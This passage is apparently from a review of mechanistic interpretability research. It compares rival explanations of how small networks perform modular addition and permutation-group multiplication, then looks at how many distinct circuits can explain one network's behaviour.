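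Other networks were harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As they increased it, networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, though wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, perhaps with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. One very wide network with ordinary attention met their definition of a Pizza, and another with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training but later lost it.

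Zhong and colleagues found clean circles in the embeddings of only about a third of their one-layer networks. The other networks' embeddings looked like lines or twisted curves when plotted, and the researchers left these for later work.

The Pizza itself covers more than one circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the four coordinates that treats *a* and *b* alike contains the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). They therefore define the Pizza by the pattern in the logits, not by the steps that produce it. The absolute-value formula above is only an example, and the circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated.

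### How the Pizza doubles an angle

To check that the neurons double the angle, Zhong and colleagues had mainly run the network on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons do it, using a constant-attention network with 512 neurons and four main frequencies. Nearly every neuron in that network works mostly with one frequency. Each neuron has a phase *φ*, an angle that determines which midpoint directions activate it most strongly. Its output weights to the logits follow a wave whose phase is almost exactly 2*φ*.

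Among the neurons with a given frequency, the phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The left side contains half the angle of the sum, and the right side contains the whole angle. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. In the trained network, the sum over neurons differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%, and Yip and colleagues could prove from the weights alone that the error was less than 70%. They then trained 150 more networks and found the same scheme in most of them.

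This is a much more detailed account of the mechanism than "the Pizza". When Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the network's logits, the Clock formula fitted better, with an *R*² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza (1 would be a perfect fit). This was surprising because the network had constant attention and did not multiply its inputs as the Clock does.

The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term to the logits proportional to

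−cos *w*(*a* − *b*) · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The added term is positive for pairs that are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest, and negative for neighbours, where it is strongest. With an illustrative weight of 0.4, the correct logit at *k* = 1 falls from 0.999 to 0.60 for (16, 15) and rises from 0.027 to 0.43 for (30, 1). The first logit was 37 times the second and is now only 1.4 times as large, so the logits are much more like those of a Clock.

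Zhong and colleagues had noticed something similar in their constant-attention network, which had three extra circles that were strongest where the main ones were weakest. But those circles did little in the finished network, which was still 99.7% accurate without them. In the network Yip and colleagues studied, the correction had a large effect on the logits. We therefore can't reliably infer the steps that produced the logits from their pattern, which is a problem for a definition of the Pizza based on that pattern.

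### The Chinese remainder theorem, exactly and approximately

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing both algorithms as versions of a more general one, based on an old result about remainders called the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition leaves thirteen possibilities: 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87. The second leaves seven: 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is in both lists. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number below 91 fits any such pair of remainders, because 91 = 7 × 13 and these factors have no common divisor except 1.

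This lets us add modulo 91 by solving two easier problems. To add 50 and 51, we first work modulo 7, where they become 1 and 2 and sum to 3. Modulo 13, they become 11 and 12 and sum to 23, which leaves 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13 is 10, which matches the direct calculation, 101 − 91 = 10.

Each list in this example is a coset, a set of numbers evenly spaced around the circle of 91 numbers. A neuron can pick out a coset if the neuron's frequency shares a factor with the modulus. For example, a wave with frequency 11 on the numbers modulo 66 repeats every six steps, so a neuron that follows it responds identically to all multiples of 6. But 59 is prime, so it has no useful cosets, and networks still learn to add modulo 59.

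McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets. A wave with frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers if the modulus is 66, and almost repeats if the modulus is 67. In the second case, if its value is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12. Moving in steps of 6 therefore changes the neuron's response only gradually, and an approximate coset is a run of numbers reached by such steps. The size of the step depends on the frequency.

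The earlier example with *p* = 59 shows how approximate cosets narrow down the answer. For a sum of 31, the five highest logits at *k* = 1 belong to 29, 30, 31, 32 and 33. At *k* = 2, where the step is 30, they belong to 31, 1, 2, 30 and 32. The lists share only 30, 31 and 32, and 31 has the highest total. Unlike in the exact theorem, no number is ruled out. Each frequency gives every number a score, and the correct number has the highest total because it is the only one that scores highest at every frequency.

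McCracken and colleagues call the general scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The network uses a number of frequencies roughly proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the modulus. For each frequency, it has neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and it adds their contributions to the logits. The Clock and the Pizza both fit this description because it does not specify how a network computes these contributions.

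### Why about log *n* frequencies are enough

The number of frequencies is the scheme's most testable part. McCracken and colleagues assume that a network has *m* frequencies, chosen at random and equally strong, and that the logit for each candidate *c* is the sum of cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*) over these frequencies *f*. The correct answer then has a logit of *m*. A wrong answer's logit can come close to *m* only if *f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n* is near a whole number for every frequency, which becomes less likely with each added frequency.

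They conclude that the correct logit is higher than every other by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

If *ρ* is ½ and *δ* is about 0.156, this simplifies to *m* > ln *n*. For *n* = 59, ln *n* is about 4.1, so five random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 0.78 over every other answer. The argument is partly heuristic because it uses an approximation accurate only near the peak of a cosine.

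To test the prediction, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors, and counted the frequencies in each network. The counts rose roughly in proportion to log *n* in all three types of network they tried: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons). Yip and colleagues also found that most of their networks for *p* = 59 had three to five main frequencies.

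But the theorem shows only that this many frequencies are enough, not that a network will learn so few. Multilayer perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned about *n*/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

The calculation also starts from the Clock's logits, which lack the Pizza's extra factor. Its success is good evidence that networks add up waves of a few frequencies, as Nanda's and Zhong's teams had already described, but much weaker evidence that the networks produce those waves in the same way.

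McCracken and colleagues have more direct evidence about the neurons. They propose that before ReLU, each neuron in the first layer computes the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. When they replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves of this kind, accuracy usually stayed at 100% across many combinations of training settings. This worked in every layer of the multilayer perceptrons and in the first layer of the transformers, but later transformer layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

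They also offer an explanation for the twisted embeddings that puzzled Zhong and colleagues. When they plotted a network's embeddings two coordinates at a time, they got a circle if both coordinates had the same frequency and a twisted curve if the frequencies differed. The twisted curves may therefore come from the choice of coordinates, not from a different algorithm.

The evidence for a specific link to the Chinese remainder theorem is more mixed. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, which McCracken and colleagues take as strong evidence that networks try to use the theorem where they can. But when multilayer perceptrons were trained with a modulus of 91 over 100,000 random seeds, all frequencies were about equally common, just as they were for the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that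 exact and approximate cosets play the same role. A scheme that allows either kind of coset fits both findings, so neither is a very severe test of it.

### A disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the trained networks Zhong and colleagues called Clocks and Pizzas hardly differ in the first place. Their starting point is the same model of a neuron. Before ReLU, a neuron with frequency *f* computes

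cos(*θₐ* + *φ*) + cos(*θ_b* + *φ*′),

where *θₐ* and *θ_b* are the angles of the two inputs on the circle for *f*, and *φ* and *φ*′ are the neuron's phases. If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes

(cos *θₐ* + cos *θ_b*) cos *φ* − (sin *θₐ* + sin *θ_b*) sin *φ*.

Every such neuron therefore depends on the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza algorithm's midpoint. These quantities fill a disc when plotted for all pairs of inputs. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on all four coordinates of the two inputs, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of *a* to those of *b* flattens the torus into the disc.

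A Clock would produce a circle instead of either shape. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would be at the same point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a circle can't form in the first layer if neurons follow their model.

They then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each algorithm. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. To see whether this was typical, they trained hundreds of networks with *p* = 59 and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron whose phases are equal is most active when *a* = *b*. In both types of transformer, the strongest inputs for most neurons were on or near the line *a* = *b*. The distributions for the two types were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart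 on a standard measure that is 0 for identical distributions. Both were about 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in each shape with a method from topology. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow. In the first layer, both types of transformer usually had a disc, and the networks with embeddings side by side had a torus. At the logits, all the networks had something close to a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the networks all compute the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes.

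Some of their results fit less well with the claim that the two transformers are equivalent. They recalculated gradient symmetricity using every combination of inputs and candidate answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used a random sample of 100. On this measure, the distance between the two types of transformer was about 0.77, which they call a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, it was only 0.21. Individual networks of the two types overlapped on both measures, so neither measure can classify every network correctly, but the types clearly differ on average.

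They also found that some first-layer neurons in transformers with ordinary attention have an extra term that depends on *a* + *b*, which requires multiplying the inputs. They describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. So the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention does seem to happen, but it contributes far less than the Clock requires.

### One algorithm, or a coarser description of two?

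The two unifying papers support different conclusions. McCracken and colleagues describe what the Clock and the Pizza have in common, which leaves open whether both exist in trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. If they are right, these networks don't have two rival mechanisms to unify.

As ideal algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza differ by the standards of causal abstraction. Suppose a researcher runs each at *k* = 1 on (16, 15) but swaps in the combined point from (30, 1). In the Clock, nothing changes, because both pairs produce the point for 31. In the Pizza, the midpoint moves almost to the centre and every logit shrinks to about a thirty-seventh of its size. A high-level algorithm that contains only the sum correctly predicts the winning answer in both, but it correctly predicts the logits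 only in the Clock.

The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is therefore a coarser description of both algorithms. McCracken and colleagues more or less accept this. They compare it to breadth-first search, a way to explore a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and at one point they place it at Marr's computational level instead of the algorithmic one. The description is still more informative than "it adds modulo 59". A network that memorized all 3,481 answers would compute the same function, but it would not need waves, and we would have no reason to expect its number of components to grow with log *n*.

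But the description does not explain everything that the finer accounts explain. The Pizza formula predicts which pairs the constant-attention network gets wrong when it has only one circle left, but a description that fits both networks equally well cannot predict this.

Some of its generality also comes from the definition of an approximate coset, which can be a run of any length, so the numbers on which a wave is positive always form one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every neuron that follows a wave will satisfy their theorem, and that most of their paper is about showing that neurons do follow waves. That finding is substantial. Calling these sets of numbers approximate cosets connects the finding to the Chinese remainder theorem but adds little evidence that networks share an algorithm.

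The case that the trained networks share a mechanism is strongest for the first layer, where both transformers mostly work with the same disc. It is weaker for the networks as a whole, because later weights can produce different logits from the same shape, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not swap activations between inputs to test this. They also report that transformers with ordinary attention are spread widely between the networks that add the embeddings and those that keep them side by side, which fits the gradual transitions and hybrids that Zhong and colleagues saw. The Clock and the Pizza may be better thought of as two ideal cases, with real networks falling at different points between them.

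## Group multiplication: rival accounts of the same network

Two teams disagreed about how the same kind of network combines two permutations, or shuffles, of five objects, whereas the Clock and Pizza dispute involved networks with slightly different designs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found no sign of this, except in one trivial case. They concluded that the network sorts permutations into classes called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found a structure that both teams had missed and that connects their accounts.

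### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, one member must leave every other unchanged when combined with it, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. Two examples are addition modulo 59 and S5, the 120 shuffles of five objects, where *xy* is the shuffle that results from doing *y* and then *x*. The order usually matters in S5, unlike in addition.

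The network receives *x* and *y*, gives a logit to each of the 120 possible answers *z*, and should give the highest logit to *xy*. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. These networks have a single layer of ReLU neurons, typically 128.

Three objects can be shuffled in six ways, which can be pictured as movements of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners. One leaves the triangle as it is, two rotate it by a third of a turn, one in each direction, and three reflect it, each swapping two corners. Each movement has a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement. Matrices that match a group in this way are a representation of it. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones.

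S5 has seven irreducible representations. The sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation assigns each shuffle a 4 × 4 matrix, which rearranges the five corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle.

Cosets come from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. Two of the triangle's six shuffles leave corner 1 in place, and they form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same shuffle gives a coset. This subgroup has three cosets, each containing the two shuffles that send corner 1 to a particular position. Similarly, the shuffles in S5 that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup with five cosets of 24 shuffles each, one for each position object 1 can take.

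### Composition through representations

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network computes the answer in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*) for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them to get *ρ*(*xy*).
3. For each *z*, it multiplies *ρ*(*xy*) by the matrix for the inverse of *z* and takes the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. This is the logit for *z*.

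If *z* is the right answer, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle's representation, the identity has trace 2, a reflection has trace 0 and a rotation has trace −1. The Clock is a special case in which a rotation matrix represents each number and the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail. Traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. Its input weights used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which matches the number of entries in a 4 × 4 matrix and a 1 × 1 matrix combined. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation, and 2 were always off.

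When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that matched *ρ*(*xy*) in the standard representation, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that matched *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*) had no effect.

The second step, matrix multiplication, was the weak point of the account. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply 1 × 1 matrices, but not how they could multiply larger ones. For the standard representation, they had evidence that the activations contained the product, but they did not explain how the network computed it.

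Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups. All the networks fitted the three-step scheme, but those with different random seeds often learned different representations. They took this as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", in which networks share specific circuits.

### Composition through cosets

Stander and colleagues noticed that many neurons' totals before ReLU took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset.

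For example, one neuron helps determine whether *xy* moves object 1 to position 5. Suppose *y* moves object 1 to position *m*, and *x* moves whatever is in position *k* to position 5. Then *xy* moves object 1 to position 5 only if *m* = *k*. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the value for *m* from the value for *k*.

If *m* and *k* are both 2, the total is 0. If *k* is 2 and *m* is 4, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron is active and lowers the logits of answers that move object 1 to position 5, relative to other answers. If *k* is 4 and *m* is 2, the total is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so other neurons have to cover this case. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and ruling out the wrong combinations leaves a single shuffle.

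Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For over 99% of neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets accounted for some of the variation in the neuron's values, and usually for almost all of it. Removing the remaining neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

They argued that cosets also explain why the logits resemble traces. In the standard representation, a shuffle's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The three-step scheme therefore gives *z* a logit equal to the number of objects that *z* and *xy* send to the same position, minus 1. A network could get the same logit by counting the cosets that contain both *z* and *xy* and subtracting 1, without multiplying any matrices.

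Finally, Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks. Swapping the weights for *x* with those for *y* reduced accuracy to about 1%. Reversing the sign of one set of weights reduced it to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which they said the representation account did not predict.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Like 59, 53 is prime and has no useful cosets, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The results were still much the same. Accuracy fell to about 4% after the swap and 0% after one sign reversal, but stayed above 99% after both reversals. Taking the absolute value lowered the loss again. The interventions are therefore weak evidence for the coset algorithm over others. An interchange intervention on the coset values would have been a more specific test.

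### A set of vectors that both teams missed

The triangle's six matrices can move a point in the plane to several places, but they always move a corner to a corner. Wu and colleagues use the term *ρ*-set for a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful *ρ*-set contains five evenly spaced vectors. In networks trained on shuffles of four objects, they found a *ρ*-set formed by the corners of a tetrahedron.

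Each neuron in their account has two vectors from the set, *b* and *b*′, and there is a neuron for every such pair. All the neurons in a circuit also share a direction, *a*. The circuit's contribution to the logit for *z* is a sum over all pairs:

−Σ *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*z*)*b*′ · ReLU[*b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀ*ρ*(*y*)*b*′].

The first term inside ReLU measures the position along *a* of the vector that *x* moves to *b*. The second measures the position along *a* of *b*′ after *y* has moved it. These positions are the coset values. In the earlier example, the five vectors lie at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along *a*, and the terms cancel when both refer to the same vector.

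The matrices appear in the formula too, but no neuron multiplies *ρ*(*x*) by *ρ*(*y*). The combined effect of *x* and *y* emerges only in the sum. Since *x* and *y* just rearrange the vectors, changing the inputs changes the order of the pairs but not which pairs there are. The sum can therefore be rewritten as

−Σ *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*b*′ · ReLU[*a*ᵀ(*b* − *b*′)].

Here *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ is the extra shuffle needed between *y* and *x* to get *z* instead of *xy*. The logit depends only on this extra shuffle, a symmetry that Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance, so the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same amount for every input.

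The triangle shows how this works. If its corners 1, 2 and 3 lie at 1, 0 and −1 along *a*, the formula gives these logits:

| Extra shuffle needed to get *z* | Trace | Logit from the *ρ*-set formula |
|---|---|---|
| None (*z* is correct) | 2 | 2 |
| Swap corners 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap corners 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap corners 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Either rotation | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the traces explain 80% of the variation in the logits, so a circuit could fit the traces well without computing them.

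Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Each team had discovered one of these properties, and neither implies the other. Both properties concern individual neurons, but the new account also describes how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons in a circuit fit together.

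It also explains a puzzling result from the first study. S5 has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest *ρ*-set has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The other representation's smallest set has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. The size of the *ρ*-set is a better predictor of which representation networks learn than the size of the matrices, which had seemed the natural measure of difficulty.

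### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues checked their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong. A program that always returns 0% meets this requirement, but its bound is uninformative. A program that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but is slow. A good explanation should give a high bound with less computation than trying every input.

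Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that used only part of this explanation took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95%. Proofs that used more of it took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%.

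The bound fell because the explanation was not exact. Wherever a network departs from its explanation, the proof must allow for the largest error the difference could cause. These worst-case errors add up across the parts of the network, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were higher for transformers that matched the explanation more closely.

For S5, Wu and colleagues' program builds an idealized network that follows the *ρ*-set formula exactly. Because of the symmetry, the program needs to run this network on only one input to find the right answer's lead over the other answers on all 14,400 inputs. It then calculates how much the differences between the real and idealized networks could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must give the right answer.

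They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to try every input, though the 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time spent finding the explanation. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

A similar program based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The coset account does not specify the exact values a neuron gives to each coset or the output weights, so the program had to use the worst case for both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the program too pessimistic, and that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The representation account does not explain how the neurons multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from it either.

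*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) observes that useful bounds generally require a causal-mechanistic explanation. A functional explanation such as "it combines two shuffles" specifies which answers are correct, but with only that explanation, the program must still check them all.

Even with a detailed explanation, someone has to work out the proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have so far done this by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

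### The networks that do not fit

Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks did not follow their formula. In some, the direction *a* varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had converged to a poor solution. In others, the circuit lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

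The formula fits other groups less well. It failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on even permutations of five objects.

All the S5 networks were almost perfectly accurate, and all had the properties that the two earlier teams had found in individual neurons. Either team could therefore have examined one of the 45 exceptions, found the expected pattern, and concluded that they understood the network. Wu and colleagues discovered from the failed proofs that this conclusion would have been wrong. It is still unclear whether the exceptions run a different algorithm or a flawed version of the same one.

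### Unification through more detail

Everyone agreed from the start that the networks combine shuffles, but this did not settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues unified the two accounts by finding out more about the weights, not by looking for a vaguer description that would cover both, as the idea of approximate cosets does for the Clock and the Pizza. This worked because both teams had described real features of the same mechanism.

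In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect some of these features. They prove that for any finite group, an idealized form of training almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation and produces a relation between input and output weights like the one Wu and colleagues observed. The proof assumes that neurons square their summed inputs instead of applying ReLU, and that training covers every possible input. They fully explain how the neurons work together only for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, which excludes S5.

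Examining networks in more detail will not always reconcile rival accounts of them. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) construct two networks that combine a sequence of group elements. A recurrent network combines the elements one after another, while a layered network combines neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on. For eight shuffles, the recurrent network takes eight steps and the layered network needs about three layers. Both compute the same product, but with different intermediate results, so examining their weights more closely would only confirm that they use different algorithms.

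## Many valid circuits inside one network

More detail reconciled the rival accounts of the S5 networks, but researchers cannot rely on this, because even a single network can have many explanations that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. Méloux and colleagues applied the term to explanations of neural networks, which are identifiable if exactly one explanation passes the accepted tests. To find out whether this ever happens, they listed every candidate explanation they could for networks small enough to allow it.

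### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Researchers usually search for explanations in one of two orders. Some first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Others first propose an algorithm and then look for places in the network that hold the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues call these approaches "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

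The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained on XOR. To test the circuit-first strategy, Méloux's team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as "or", to each neuron in these circuits by choosing a threshold above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. An interpretation was valid if every neuron's value always agreed with its gate. The circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

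To test the algorithm-first strategy on this network, they proposed only two algorithms. They found 159 ways to map these onto the neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one such mapping.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first counts are too low because the team counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

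Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at four gates.

The largest network in the study distinguishes handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It was too big to search completely, but its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can continue any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier layers contain one, and none if they don't. This is limited evidence about larger networks, since the searched part is about the size of the XOR network.

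### Which explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, two incompatible explanations can both be true.

Some interpretations differ only in how they describe the same circuit. For another XOR network, the team listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. A certain neuron computes "not both" in half of them and "neither" in the other half, depending on the activation threshold. Its activation is above −0.003 unless both inputs are 1, and above 0.321 only if both inputs are 0. The activation therefore falls as the number of ones rises. Both labels are correct but incomplete descriptions of a neuron that in effect counts the ones.

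Explanations that differ in location can also both be true. If a network computes "a or b" in its first layer and passes the value on to its second, an explanation that locates it in either layer is right. Claims that each of the 85 perfect circuits can compute XOR on its own are also compatible. They conflict if someone adds that one circuit is the only part the intact network relies on.

Other explanations do conflict. Two of the 24 interpretations agree about every neuron except the output. In the first, the output is the opposite of a neuron *u*, while in the second, it is 1 when *u* is 0 and a neighbouring neuron *v* is 1. Ordinary inputs cannot distinguish the two, because *v* is always 1 when *u* is 0. But a researcher can run the network on (0, 1) and replace *v* with its value from (1, 1), which is 0. The output should then stay at 1 under the first interpretation and drop to 0 under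 the second.

The 45,543 interpretations passed a consistency test that uses only ordinary inputs, so that test can't settle this. An interchange intervention can, and researchers already have that test. Some of the 45,543 interpretations might fail it, while the 159 mappings have already passed it.

### Circuits that look different but do the same work

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers rely on automated searches. One of these, ACDC, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the information passing along each connection with information from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

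In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to study copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth, the control, mixed them. Each condition had three sets of prompts, and the researchers extracted one circuit for each model and prompt set, 75 in total.

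The circuits alone suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. In all five, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference in overlap was small. In Pythia 1.4B, overlap (the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit) averaged 0.39 within bands and 0.37 between them, so repeating the search with new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band.

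The researchers then tested how the differences affect performance. Connections found in only one condition could not perform the task alone. When added to the connections common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy on other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The core also contains most of the attention heads known to continue repeated patterns. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

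The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

Their tests might have found no separate mechanisms because the tests were too weak to detect them. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components. The circuit searches and transfer tests detected the difference in all six. The method can therefore detect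 mechanisms that are this distinct, but it could still miss subtler differences, such as ones inside a single component.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit. The more common source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit. In Pythia 1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions were about 12% accurate on the edge-level test and about 97% accurate on the source-level test. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that this incomplete circuit explained almost everything.

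### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

The circuits in these experiments turned out different without anyone trying to make them so. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits by penalizing each new one for reusing connections from earlier ones. They required each circuit to work with all connections outside it set to zero. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2, they found two circuits that share only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%.

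| Measurement | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active while the model runs normally. But the last row is evidence that they are not independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model does no better than guessing between the two names. Either the 96 connections B shares with A are essential, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

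Across 20 searches with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence against even a small common core. However, requiring a connection to appear in every circuit is very strict. One with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Bayat Makou's team required presence in only three of five conditions, which partly explains why they found a substantial core. The 11 connections also reached over 90% accuracy on their own, so they look very much like a core.

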